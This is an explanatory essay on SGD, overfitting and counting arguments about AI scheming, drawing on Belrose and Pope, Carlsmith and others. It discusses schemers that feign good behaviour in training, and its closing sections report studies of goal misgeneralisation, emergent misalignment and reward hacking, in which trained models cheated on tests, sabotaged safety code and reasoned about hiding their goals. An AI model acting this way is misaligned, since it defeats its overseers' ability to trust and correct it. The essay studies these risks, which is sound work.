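# Will transformative AI be trained with stochastic gradient descent, and what does that mean for arguments from overfitting?

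## Stochastic gradient descent, overfitting and the argument from counting

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a method for training neural networks, the computer models behind most of today's artificial intelligence. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of additions and multiplications. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and large networks have billions of them. SGD starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly, each time in a direction that lowers the network's error on a few randomly chosen examples.

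Since 2024, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has figured in a dispute about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system might scheme, behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Some researchers take this possibility seriously partly because so many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning implies that ordinary neural networks fail on examples outside their training data, which they mostly do not. How far this reply applies to transformative AI depends partly on the SGD premise, the claim that developers will train such AI with some variant of SGD.

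### How SGD works

Training needs a set of examples with known answers and a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from those answers. At each step the computer draws a small random batch of examples, works out the loss on that batch and applies the update

w ← w − η∇L(w; batch)

Here w is the list of all the weights and L(w; batch) is the loss on the batch. The gradient ∇L has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Because of the minus sign, each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η, a small positive number, scales the step. "Stochastic" refers to the random draw of the batch.

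For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. Currently w is 1, and the batch holds one example, with input 2 and correct answer 6. The model outputs 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The derivative of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the update raises w from 1 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. Further steps bring w towards 3, where the error is zero.

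Backpropagation computes the gradient in a network with many layers. It applies the chain rule of calculus from the loss back to the first layer, which gives the slope for every weight in one backward pass.

Practitioners often use variants of SGD, such as Adam or Muon, which rescale or average the batch gradients before using them to update the weights. The SGD premise covers these variants too.

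### Overfitting, and why large models seemed doomed to it

A network's training error is its error on the examples that SGD used. Its test error is its error on other examples of the same kind, which the developers held back. Generalisation means performance on examples not seen in training, and overfitting means doing well on the training examples but badly on new ones of the same kind. A lookup table that stores every training answer and outputs zero for everything else is an extreme case of overfitting, because it has no training error but has learned nothing useful. Researchers call new examples "out of distribution" when they differ in kind from the training examples.

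Belrose and Pope recall that before the rise of deep learning, many people assumed that a model with more parameters than data points would overfit. They cite the 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, which argues this with an example using polynomials. A small version of the example needs only school algebra.

Take three data points on the straight line y = x, namely (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and fit them with a cubic, which has four coefficients. Every curve of the form

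y = x + k·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

passes exactly through all three points, because the added term is zero at x = 0, 1 and 2. The number k can be anything at all, and the training error is zero whatever its value. Away from the data the curves fly apart. At x = 4 the line gives 4 and the cubic gives 4 + 24k, which is 28 for k = 1 and −116 for k = −5. To land within 1 of the right value, k has to lie between −1/24 and 1/24. If k is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, the chance of that is 1 in 240. A polynomial of the fourth degree has two such free numbers, and each further coefficient adds another.

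A network with billions of weights seems to have the same problem on a much larger scale. *SGD: The Role of Implicit Regularization, Batch-size and Multiple Epochs* (2021) notes, citing earlier findings, that the training loss of a large model often has several global minima, some of which perform poorly on new data. Yet SGD often seems to find weights that generalise. Theorists disagree about how much of this is due to SGD itself.

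### Two counting arguments

A counting argument concludes that an outcome will probably have a property because most of the possible outcomes have it. The polynomial example uses one to conclude that a fitted cubic will probably extrapolate badly, because most of the cubics that fit the data do. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith sets out a counting argument about the goals of AI systems.

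Carlsmith considers a model that earns reward in training, for instance by collecting gold coins within an episode, which is one bounded stretch of activity. The model might get high reward because it values the gold coins of that episode, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. Each of these goals is fairly specific. A schemer, by contrast, could care about almost anything beyond the episode, so long as getting high reward now helps it keep that goal and act on it later. Carlsmith is explicit that the argument depends on good behaviour in training being a sensible strategy for a model with such a goal. If it is, a much wider range of goals leads to scheming than to high reward without scheming.

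Belrose and Pope keep the form of this argument and change its subject.

| Step | Overfitting | Scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function. | A model that earns high reward without scheming has to have a fairly specific goal. |
| 2 | A network that overfits can give any output whatever on unseen examples. | A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode. |
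| 3 | So, among networks that fit the training data, more overfit than generalise. | So, among models that earn high reward, more are schemers than not. |
| 4 | Other things equal, SGD will probably produce a network that overfits. | Other things equal, SGD will probably produce a schemer. |

They argue that since the conclusion about overfitting is false, nobody should trust the pattern of inference. They add that the premises about overfitting are better supported than those about scheming. Mathematicians can count the functions that agree with a training set exactly, but nobody has produced a comparable count of goals. Carlsmith grants that the space of possible goals is not well defined, and that he uses "count" loosely to refer to a measure, a rule that assigns sizes to sets, including infinite ones. In comments on the essay, Belrose wrote that she knew of no mathematics behind the argument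 for scheming. She also stressed that she does not think the overfitting argument is sound, and that she wants readers to notice that it fails.

Carlsmith himself had doubts about the last step, from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer". It works most naturally if SGD is equally likely to produce any of the high-reward models, and he saw no good reason to assume so. Learning methods have inductive biases, meaning that factors other than the data make some solutions more likely than others. In one of his examples, Bob has gone out to eat in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob likes Mexican food better, that ratio is a poor guide to where he went.

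Carlsmith also uses an illustration he credits to Ben Garfinkel. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but people still build cars because they do not arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith then supposes that there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps would cancel the imbalance, and a large training run may take a million. He made up the ratio, so the calculation is not evidence of how likely scheming is, but it shows that a modest amount of selection can offset an enormous ratio in a count.

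For these reasons Carlsmith calls the version in the table the "strict" counting argument and puts more weight on a "hazy" one, which he describes as informal and unprincipled. In the hazy version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer with high reward, so without a strong account of why training would avoid them, the possibility should be taken seriously. Belrose and Pope answer that a hazy argument for overfitting is just as easy to make. There also seem to be lots of ways to overfit, and many machine learning researchers once found that thought appealing. The parallel is partly fair, but the hazy argument has a weaker conclusion than the strict one. It supports taking a possibility seriously until we have better information, as we now do for overfitting.

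### Counting the ways to add two numbers

Belrose and Pope show the size of the mismatch with an experiment from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a study of how network performance changes with scale. In that study, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models, to add two numbers of up to four digits.

Each of the two numbers can take 10,000 values, from 0 to 9,999, so there are 10,000² = 10^8 possible problems. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible answers. A function, in the sense that matters here, is a complete answer sheet that assigns one of the 19,999 answers to each of the 10^8 problems. The number of such sheets is

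19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

and exactly one of them is correct addition throughout. Now fix the answers to 992 training problems. The other 99,999,008 remain free, which leaves

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

functions with perfect training accuracy. The training data have removed a factor of about 10^4,267, an immense number by any ordinary standard, and have barely touched the exponent.

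Suppose training picked uniformly at random from the remaining functions. The network would then have a 1 in 19,999 chance of answering any unseen problem correctly, so it would solve about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million. Belrose and Pope report that so few of these functions have more than 50 per cent test accuracy that high-precision software rounded the proportion to zero. A standard bound on the binomial distribution, calculated with logarithms to avoid this rounding, puts the proportion below 1 in 10^184,000,000. By this reasoning, almost every network that learns the 992 problems should fail on almost all the others.

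The networks did much better than that, although not perfectly. Caballero and colleagues measured test cross-entropy, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct output, so that lower is better. They averaged over more than a thousand training runs at each size of training set. The measured values appear in the code they published, which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023) call *Code Release for "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" (BNSL) paper*:

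| Training examples | Test cross-entropy | Equivalent probability on the correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 2.14 | 12% |
| 480 | 2.03 | 13% |
| 640 | 1.51 | 22% |
| 736 | 0.97 | 38% |
| 928 | 0.56 | 57% |

The last column converts each cross-entropy c into e^(−c), the geometric average of the probabilities. The list stops at 928 examples. Belrose and Pope's figure of 992 matches a separate experiment in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* that kept the training set at that size and varied the number of training steps.

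These numbers support the essay's main point, with a qualification. The published figures are cross-entropies, not accuracies, so they do not show whether the networks got more than half of the unseen sums entirely right, but they do rule out anything like a uniform draw. The count of functions also does not capture how performance changes with the number of examples. The networks hardly improved on unseen problems between 160 and 480 examples. Caballero and colleagues place the change to a steeper rate of improvement at around 415 examples, and by 928 the loss had fallen to about a quarter of its starting value. Under a uniform draw, the chance of answering an unseen problem correctly would stay at 1 in 19,999 whether the training set held 160 examples or 928, because knowing some entries on a random answer sheet gives no information about the others.

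The counting argument also wrongly implies that larger networks generalise worse, because they can represent more functions and most of those functions do badly on the test set. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse, if developers adjust the starting weights and learning rate to the width.

An experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, which Belrose and Pope describe, shows that networks can represent the bad functions, so the counting argument cannot be rescued by supposing otherwise. Goldstein's group added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks classified the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on the test set, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary SGD produced a network with perfect training accuracy that scored 98.5 per cent on the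 test set. The bad networks often lay close to this one in the space of weights, so ordinary training could have reached them but did not.

### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the error in both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the principle that someone with no reason to favour any outcome of a random process should give all the outcomes equal probability. Applied to the answer sheets for addition, it implies that every sheet is equally likely, which the experiment contradicts.

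The principle owes much of its appeal to coins and dice, which Belrose and Pope consider poor evidence for it. Manufacturers make dice so that each face comes up about one time in six, and people would not use coins to settle bets if ordinary coins were lopsided. Even for a fair die, the principle fails if the outcomes are described differently. A falling die can turn to any angle, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner, so its final orientations are far from equally likely. With a crude enough description, the principle gives any event a probability of one half, since the event either happens or does not.

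The standard illustration of this problem is a paradox that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. He considered an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and asked how likely a random chord of the circle is to be longer than a side of the triangle. Three methods of drawing the chord all seem reasonable.

- Choose two points on the circumference and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one of the points. The chord is longer than a side when the other point falls on the arc between the two remaining corners, and this arc is a third of the circumference. The probability is 1/3.
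- Choose a radius, choose a point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side when the point lies in the half of the radius nearer the centre. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose a point anywhere inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord. The chord is longer than a side when the point falls within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

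Each method treats a different quantity as uniformly distributed. "A chord at random" has no definite probability until someone says how to draw the chord. The cubic curves have a milder version of the same problem. The figure of 1 in 240 came from letting k range from −10 to 10, and a range from −1 to 1 would have made it 1 in 24.

The choice of what to count is also open for neural networks. Commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, citing the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, objected that the right things to count are specifications written as strings of bits, not functions. Suppose every string has 100 bits. A function that takes 20 bits to specify leaves 80 bits free, so it appears in 2^80 strings, while a function that takes 90 bits appears in only 2^10. Counting strings therefore heavily favours simple functions. If simple functions are also the ones that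 generalise, this count no longer implies overfitting. The commenters hold that it still favours misaligned goals, because a specification that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that fixes the goal humans want.

Belrose replied that this version describes Solomonoff induction, an idealised learning method that weighs all possible programs and that no physical computer could carry out. She saw no reason to apply its conclusions to gradient descent. She argued that "lots of ways" has a definite meaning only once someone specifies a measure over networks, and that whether schemers have a large measure is then an empirical question. Her demand for a measure seems right, and it applies to both sides. The addition example refutes a uniform measure over functions, but not every measure under which schemers might be common.

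Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope discuss, would keep the principle of indifference but apply it only to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. If an AI system had a separate component that held its goal, and that goal explained its behaviour, one could be indifferent between goals without being indifferent between behaviours. The argument about scheming could then succeed even if the argument about overfitting failed. Belrose and Pope reject the idea of a separate goal component. They regard talk of an AI's goals as a way of summarising patterns in its behaviour, and they note that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. A reader who finds a separate goal component plausible has less reason to accept that the two arguments must succeed or fail together.

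Belrose and Pope estimate the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The case of overfitting could not support so low a figure alone, because it only removes a reason to expect scheming and does not give a reason to rule it out. They also rely on claims about inductive bias. One is that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue.

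AviS, a commenter on LessWrong, objected to the choice of overfitting as the test case. AviS argued that people use SGD because it generalises well, so its success in avoiding overfitting is an exception by design, and counting arguments might still hold for almost everything else about almost all learning methods. Belrose answered that she did not see why this mattered "unless you think transformative AI won't be trained with some variant of SGD". She added that a counting argument always needs a reason why a uniform prior makes sense in the case at hand.

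## What follows if transformative AI is trained with SGD

In reply to Belrose, AviS agreed that counting arguments are weak overall but argued that SGD's success on new data is a poor counterexample to them, even if SGD does produce transformative AI. Researchers picked SGD because of that success, so most other counting arguments about SGD might still be correct.

How much this matters depends on what one wants to conclude from SGD's record. People on both sides of the dispute move between three inferences:

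- SGD produces networks that do not overfit, so transformative AI will not overfit.
- The counting argument for overfitting fails, so counting arguments in general are unreliable.
- SGD produces networks that do not overfit, so AI trained with SGD will not scheme.

Suppose a firm hires only typists who pass a speed test. Its typists are fast, and the next one it hires this way will probably be fast too. But the firm has learned nothing about how fast people type in general or whether its typists are honest. Assuming that transformative AI will be trained with SGD is like assuming that the next hire will take the same test. This assumption helps predict the next hire's speed, but it doesn't help answer the other two questions.

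### Overfitting in transformative AI

If developers train transformative AI with a variant of SGD, researchers' reasons for selecting the method do not weaken the inference about overfitting. SGD has long produced networks that do well on new examples of the same kind as their training data, which is a good reason to expect it to continue doing so. Belrose's first answer to AviS is correct on this point.

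The conclusion would probably hold even if transformative AI were not trained with SGD. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* says that if deep learning did not generalise the way humans want, "it wouldn't be economically useful". The same reasoning applies to any successor, since a company would drop a new training method if the resulting system failed on everything outside its training set. Such a system also couldn't change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, because most of the work in an economy consists of cases that are not in any training set. Transformative AI therefore generalises almost by definition, however it is trained. If it is trained with SGD, we can also use SGD's track record to estimate how well it will generalise and on what.

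### What selection does to the evidence

AviS's objection has force against the inference about counting arguments in general. We can calculate how much with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. A ratio of 1 means the observation favours neither. Here the hypotheses are that counting arguments are a reliable guide to what learning methods do, and that they are not. The observation is that the learning method in general use does not overfit.

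Suppose researchers adopt only methods that generalise. The method in general use was then certain to generalise whether or not counting arguments are reliable, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and someone who began at even odds should stay there. Now suppose researchers adopted SGD purely because it is fast, and that a method chosen for speed would generalise with probability 0.1 if counting arguments are reliable and 0.9 if they are not. The likelihood ratio is then 9 to 1 against counting arguments, and even odds become a 90 per cent probability that they are unreliable.

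The truth could lie between the two cases. Let s be the probability that adoption depended on generalisation. If it did, the observation was guaranteed. The overall probability of the observation is then s + (1 − s) × 0.1 if counting arguments are reliable and s + (1 − s) × 0.9 if they are not.

| s | Probability if reliable | Probability if unreliable | Ratio against counting arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
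| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Even a small amount of selection removes most of the evidence. If there was a one-in-five chance that researchers would have rejected a method that overfits, the ratio falls from 9 to about 3.

A method that generalises is also weaker evidence against counting arguments if researchers tried many others before settling on it. If each method has a 10% chance of generalising when counting arguments are reliable, the chance that at least one of five independent methods generalises is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. When counting arguments are unreliable, that chance is almost 1, which makes a success about 2.4 times as likely. With twenty methods, the ratio falls to 1.1, so a success provides very little evidence.

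The probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 are only illustrative, but the calculation is useful because it identifies the historical facts that would settle the matter: why researchers adopted SGD and how badly the alternatives did on new data.

### Why researchers adopted SGD

SGD is older than deep learning and descends from a method that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951 for finding where a function reaches a given value when one can only measure it with noise. It appealed to machine learning researchers mainly because each update takes less computation. Computing the exact gradient of the training loss requires going through every training example before updating the weights once. With a million examples and batches of 100, SGD updates the weights 10,000 times in the same pass.

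Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet gave a theory of this advantage in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007). They split a model's excess error into three parts. Approximation error arises because even the best model of the chosen type is imperfect, estimation error because the training set is a finite sample, and optimisation error because training stops before it reaches the minimum of the training loss. Driving the optimisation error down to almost nothing makes sense when data are scarce and computing time is not, but when data are plentiful and time is short, the time is better spent on more examples.

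With enough data, SGD reaches a given error on new examples before full gradient descent does, even though it is a poor optimiser by the usual standard. SGD needs time proportional to 1/ρ to bring the optimisation error down to ρ, while full gradient descent needs time proportional to log(1/ρ), which grows far more slowly as ρ shrinks. But the time for full gradient descent also grows in proportion to the number of training examples, unlike the time for SGD.

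Bottou demonstrated the difference by training a linear classifier on about 780,000 news articles. An established solver took 23,642 seconds (more than six and a half hours), a newer one took 66 seconds, and SGD took 1.4 seconds. Their test errors were 6.02, 6.03 and 6.02 per cent respectively, so SGD was faster but generalised no better. The training loss of such a classifier has a single minimum, so all three methods reached nearly the same solution. The result therefore doesn't help explain why deep networks avoid overfitting, but it is good evidence that people valued SGD for its speed.

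This history counts against the strongest form of AviS's objection, that researchers chose SGD precisely because it generalises, but it does not reduce s to zero. Bottou and Bousquet measured success by error on new data, and anyone choosing an optimiser for a neural network checks performance on held-out examples before trusting it. If SGD had reliably produced lookup tables, researchers would have rejected it despite its speed.

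Speed and generalisation can also be hard to separate. In another comment, AviS asked why Adam does better than plain SGD on transformers if the optimiser doesn't affect generalisation, and then wondered whether Adam just reaches a lower training loss. When a network sees most of its training text only once, better generalisation and lower training loss are nearly the same explanation. Each batch is new to the network and works as a small test, so an optimiser that lowers the training loss faster also lowers the test loss faster.

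A value of s in the middle of the table seems about right. The success of SGD would then be modest evidence against counting arguments, with a ratio of perhaps 2 or 3.

### The techniques against overfitting

A commenter on the essay argued that the first attempts to train neural networks probably went wrong in many ways, including overfitting, and that researchers then developed techniques to use with SGD that avoid it. The fact that people who use these techniques now see little overfitting doesn't show that the pioneers were wrong to expect it. On this view, developers still have to find the techniques that would prevent scheming, and they may not get many attempts.

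Researchers used several techniques to reduce overfitting. Weight decay penalises large weights. Early stopping ends the training run when the error on held-out examples starts to rise. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each step.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that limits how much the techniques can explain. The researchers trained an image classifier on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It reached a test accuracy of about 89 per cent with weight decay and artificially varied copies of the training images, and about 86 per cent without either. The same kind of network could also fit the training images perfectly when the researchers gave them random labels, so it had ample capacity to memorise. Guessing would have scored 10 per cent. The two techniques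 therefore account for about three of the 79 points above guessing, and something else accounts for the other 76.

The commenter could reply that researchers also found the "something else" by trial and error. They chose the network's architecture and the scale of its starting weights after many failures, including failures to generalise. This extends the selection objection to the whole recipe. The broader objection is harder to assess than the claim about SGD, because nobody has a full record of which recipes researchers abandoned and why.

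### Whether overfitting was a reasonable thing to expect

Carlsmith defended his reasoning differently in comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He accepted that a hazy counting argument would have led people to take overfitting seriously before they had any data. He did not think this discredited the argument, because people reasoning under ignorance will often assign substantial probability to things that turn out false. He thought that someone who knew all about the paradoxes of the principle of indifference, but nothing about how neural networks behave, should not have been very surprised if SGD had overfitted.

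Carlsmith returns to Bob, the diner from his report. This time the city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. We learn that Bob spent an afternoon playing golf because he prefers it to films. Carlsmith doubts that this should do much to change our view of where Bob had dinner.

We can quantify "much" with a simple model. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob picks venues at random, so that the counts are a perfect guide, and a 50 per cent chance that he picks the type of venue first, with each of the three types equally likely. Before we learn about the golf, the probability that he ate Chinese food is 62 per cent, the average of 91 per cent if he picks at random and 33 per cent if he picks the type first. Golf had a 9 per cent chance in the first case and a 33 per cent chance in the second,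 so learning about it lowers the probability that he picks at random from 50 to 21 per cent, and the probability of a Chinese dinner to 46 per cent. This is a larger change than Carlsmith implies, but Chinese food is still the most likely dinner by a wide margin. So one failure of counting should make us trust counts less, but not ignore them.

Carlsmith added that a different kind of evidence would persuade him more. If we had watched Bob cross another city to find one of its few Mexican restaurants, we would know something about his taste in food. The equivalent for SGD would be a property that generalising networks share, that SGD demonstrably favours and that schemers lack. He could not see which property Belrose and Pope had in mind. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but some people argue that it favours schemers, because a schemer needs only a very simple goal.

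Belrose and Pope had anticipated the appeal to simplicity and argued that, like counting, it would wrongly predict overfitting. An overfitting network could output a constant on everything outside the training set, which is about as simple as a rule can be, so by this reasoning SGD should prefer overfitting. Carlsmith objected that a function which matches all the training data and then switches abruptly to a constant does not seem simple. His objection is sound if simplicity is a property of the whole function, and most accounts of why networks generalise treat it that way. The constant-output example therefore weakens simplicity arguments less than the addition example weakens uniform counting.

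Carlsmith also asked them for an alternative to indifference reasoning. If a thousand people live in a town, one of them is a murderer, and we know nothing else, most people would put the chance that it is Mortimer Snodgrass, a resident, at around one in a thousand, even though nobody built the town to work like a die. Carlsmith wanted an explanation of why that estimate seems reasonable that doesn't also justify some worry about schemers. An explanation that simply bans indifference reasoning would have trouble accounting for the estimate.

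### Counting arguments without SGD

Belrose's second answer to AviS is that a counting argument always needs a reason for treating the outcomes as equally likely. This answer avoids the problem of selection because it does not depend on SGD's record. If she is right, the overfitting case only illustrates an existing flaw in the counting argument, and it does not matter how researchers came to choose SGD or whether they will keep using it.

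Lotteries meet Belrose's requirement. Most tickets lose and the draw gives every ticket the same chance, so a given ticket will probably lose. Some counting arguments about SGD meet it too. In a neural network layer of 1,000 identical units, reordering the units along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, so there are 1,000 × 999 × … × 1, or about 4 × 10^2567, versions of the same network. Before training, each unit draws its starting weights from the same distribution, and SGD treats all the units alike. This symmetry makes every ordering equally likely, so two training runs will almost certainly produce different ones. AviS was therefore right that counting arguments about SGD can succeed.

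Nobody has found a comparable symmetry between goals. The May 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the usual argument, that the larger class is more likely "absent any strong reason" to expect the smaller. That clause puts the burden of proof on whoever expects the smaller class, whereas Belrose puts it on whoever assumes that all goals are equally likely. Much of the dispute over counting is about who bears this burden, and no experiment on overfitting can resolve that, since both sides agree about what happened in that case.

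Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the worry about random goals with the creationist argument that evolution could not have found a working protein because almost none of the possible arrangements work. This is a mistake, because evolution proceeds in small steps and keeps what works, and working proteins resemble one another. The proteins with which humans detect red and green light, for example, are about 96 per cent alike, so the path from one to the other is short however many useless proteins exist. Gyges finds the same mistake in a 2024 paper which argued that no machine could learn to hold a conversation, because a fifteen-minute one has about 10^270 possible situations.

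The selection objection applies to these cases too, since people discuss evolution because it produced people. But the reason the counts mislead does not depend on how anyone chose the examples. A search that builds on partial success does not sample evenly, and this is true of many methods besides SGD. The claim that counting arguments are generally unreliable therefore does not depend on transformative AI being trained with SGD.

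### What a test set cannot show

The inference from generalisation to the absence of scheming matters most for safety, but the premise that transformative AI will be trained with SGD is too weak to support it. A network that overfits does badly on held-out examples, whereas a schemer would do well on them because doing well is part of its plan. Carlsmith made this point against the suggestion that SGD is biased towards models that behave alike in training and testing, arguing that a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

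Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, drew a stronger conclusion in later comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He argued that for a sufficiently capable and informed system, every goal is compatible with every problem solved in training, because the best way to achieve almost any goal is to give the right answers until training is over. Training data would then not narrow down the system's goals. He accepted that this kind of planning is far beyond simple game-playing agents, and that if something else rules it out, counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom. His argument depends on whether a system can plan this way, regardless of which optimiser trained it.

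The gap between test results and behaviour elsewhere has a mathematical side. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, show that language models with the same test loss can behave very differently on unusual input. Suppose that p gives the true probability of each piece of text x and q gives the model's. The standard measure of the difference between them is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

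and it is zero for a perfect model. Text that never occurs has p(x) = 0 and contributes nothing to the sum. A model can therefore continue such text in any way at all and still have a perfect score.

Rare text contributes almost nothing to the average loss. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up one millionth of the data and has only one correct continuation, to which the model gives a probability of 0.001. This adds only 0.000001 × log(1,000), or about 0.000007, to the average loss, too little to notice, even though the model gets those prompts almost entirely wrong. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result about learning in context, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They show that, in a simplified setting, a model can be arbitrarily close to a competent one and still give the wrong answer to long prompts containing such examples.

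They also trained a transformer on strings such as "aaabbb", which obey two rules: the a's and b's are equal in number, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the model openings such as "abaa", which already break the second rule, and checked whether it would still balance the letters, although nothing in the loss rewards this. Over 20 training runs, it did so 43.7 per cent of the time on openings of eight letters, whereas an untrained model never did. They trained two further models with an extra term that pushed one towards balancing and the other away from it. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely on the strings that broke the second rule.

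The 43.7 per cent result partly supports Belrose and Pope. Ordinary training extended a sensible rule to a situation where the model could have done anything, which must be due to an inductive bias. But the bias worked less than half the time, even though the rule was very simple, and the test loss did not indicate whether it had worked.

Behaviour on unusual input can vary from run to run even when the optimiser, network and data are all held fixed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the random elements of training. All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the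 second, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

Belrose and Pope cite contrary evidence from John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance on familiar data predicts performance on fairly different data across many tasks and types of network. A commenter pointed out that this work mainly compares two kinds of test performance and leaves out the training set, so the relationship with training performance may be looser. The more important limit is that Miller's group measured accuracy on tasks with agreed answers, and a system can be highly accurate in unfamiliar conditions while using its competence in ways nobody intended.

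### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, gives the best-known example of a system that is competent but hasn't learned the intended goal. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, called the reward, and training adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The adjustment usually follows a gradient computed from a batch of attempts, so this section's assumption of SGD covers it. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

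When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It had not overfitted in the usual sense, because it could still avoid obstacles in levels it had never seen. But it used those skills to reach the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training.

A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* noted that placing the coin at random in just a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem, and regarded this as evidence against the pessimists. An astronomical number of peculiar rules would fit those few episodes and still ignore the coin elsewhere, but the agent learned to get the coin instead.

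CoinRun therefore supports each side in part. The intended goal was easy to teach once the data distinguished it from the alternative. But the researchers knew which two goals the training had confused, and they could see the agent run past the coin. Another commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* described ordinary development as a similar process, in which developers see a network do something unwanted, guess which kind of variety the data lack, collect more data and try again. This loop produces much of the good generalisation that users see. But it depends on somebody noticing the failure, and a schemer would try to hide it.

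### Narrow training with wide effects

Work on language models in 2025 found unintended generalisation that was much harder to predict. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. For example, it proposed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

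The comparison models are the most informative part of the study. One was trained on the same flawed code, but the users in its training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Another learned to write flawed code only when the request contained a certain cue. It gave misaligned answers when the cue was present but rarely otherwise, so a tester who did not know the cue would have found little wrong.

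MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied a more realistic route in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by a trick instead of doing the task, for instance by making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, taken from Anthropic's own training, that they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking.

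At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, its results worsened on every test of misalignment, though nobody had trained it to do anything worse. It tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12 per cent of the cases where it was given work on that code. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them in about half of its responses. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks where it acted on its own.

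One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It cheated as much as before, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

Both studies used the same type of optimiser throughout, but the outcome depended on how the prompts presented the behaviour. Training on the same flawed code made a model hostile when the prompts didn't ask for flaws, but left it harmless when they did. Knowing that developers will use a variant of SGD would not have been enough to predict which result would occur.

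Neither study produced a schemer from ordinary training. The researchers supplied the flawed code in one case and the descriptions of tricks in the other, and much of the misbehaviour was obvious. The studies are stronger evidence that training can have wide effects its designers did not choose than that a model will spontaneously form and hide a long-term plan.

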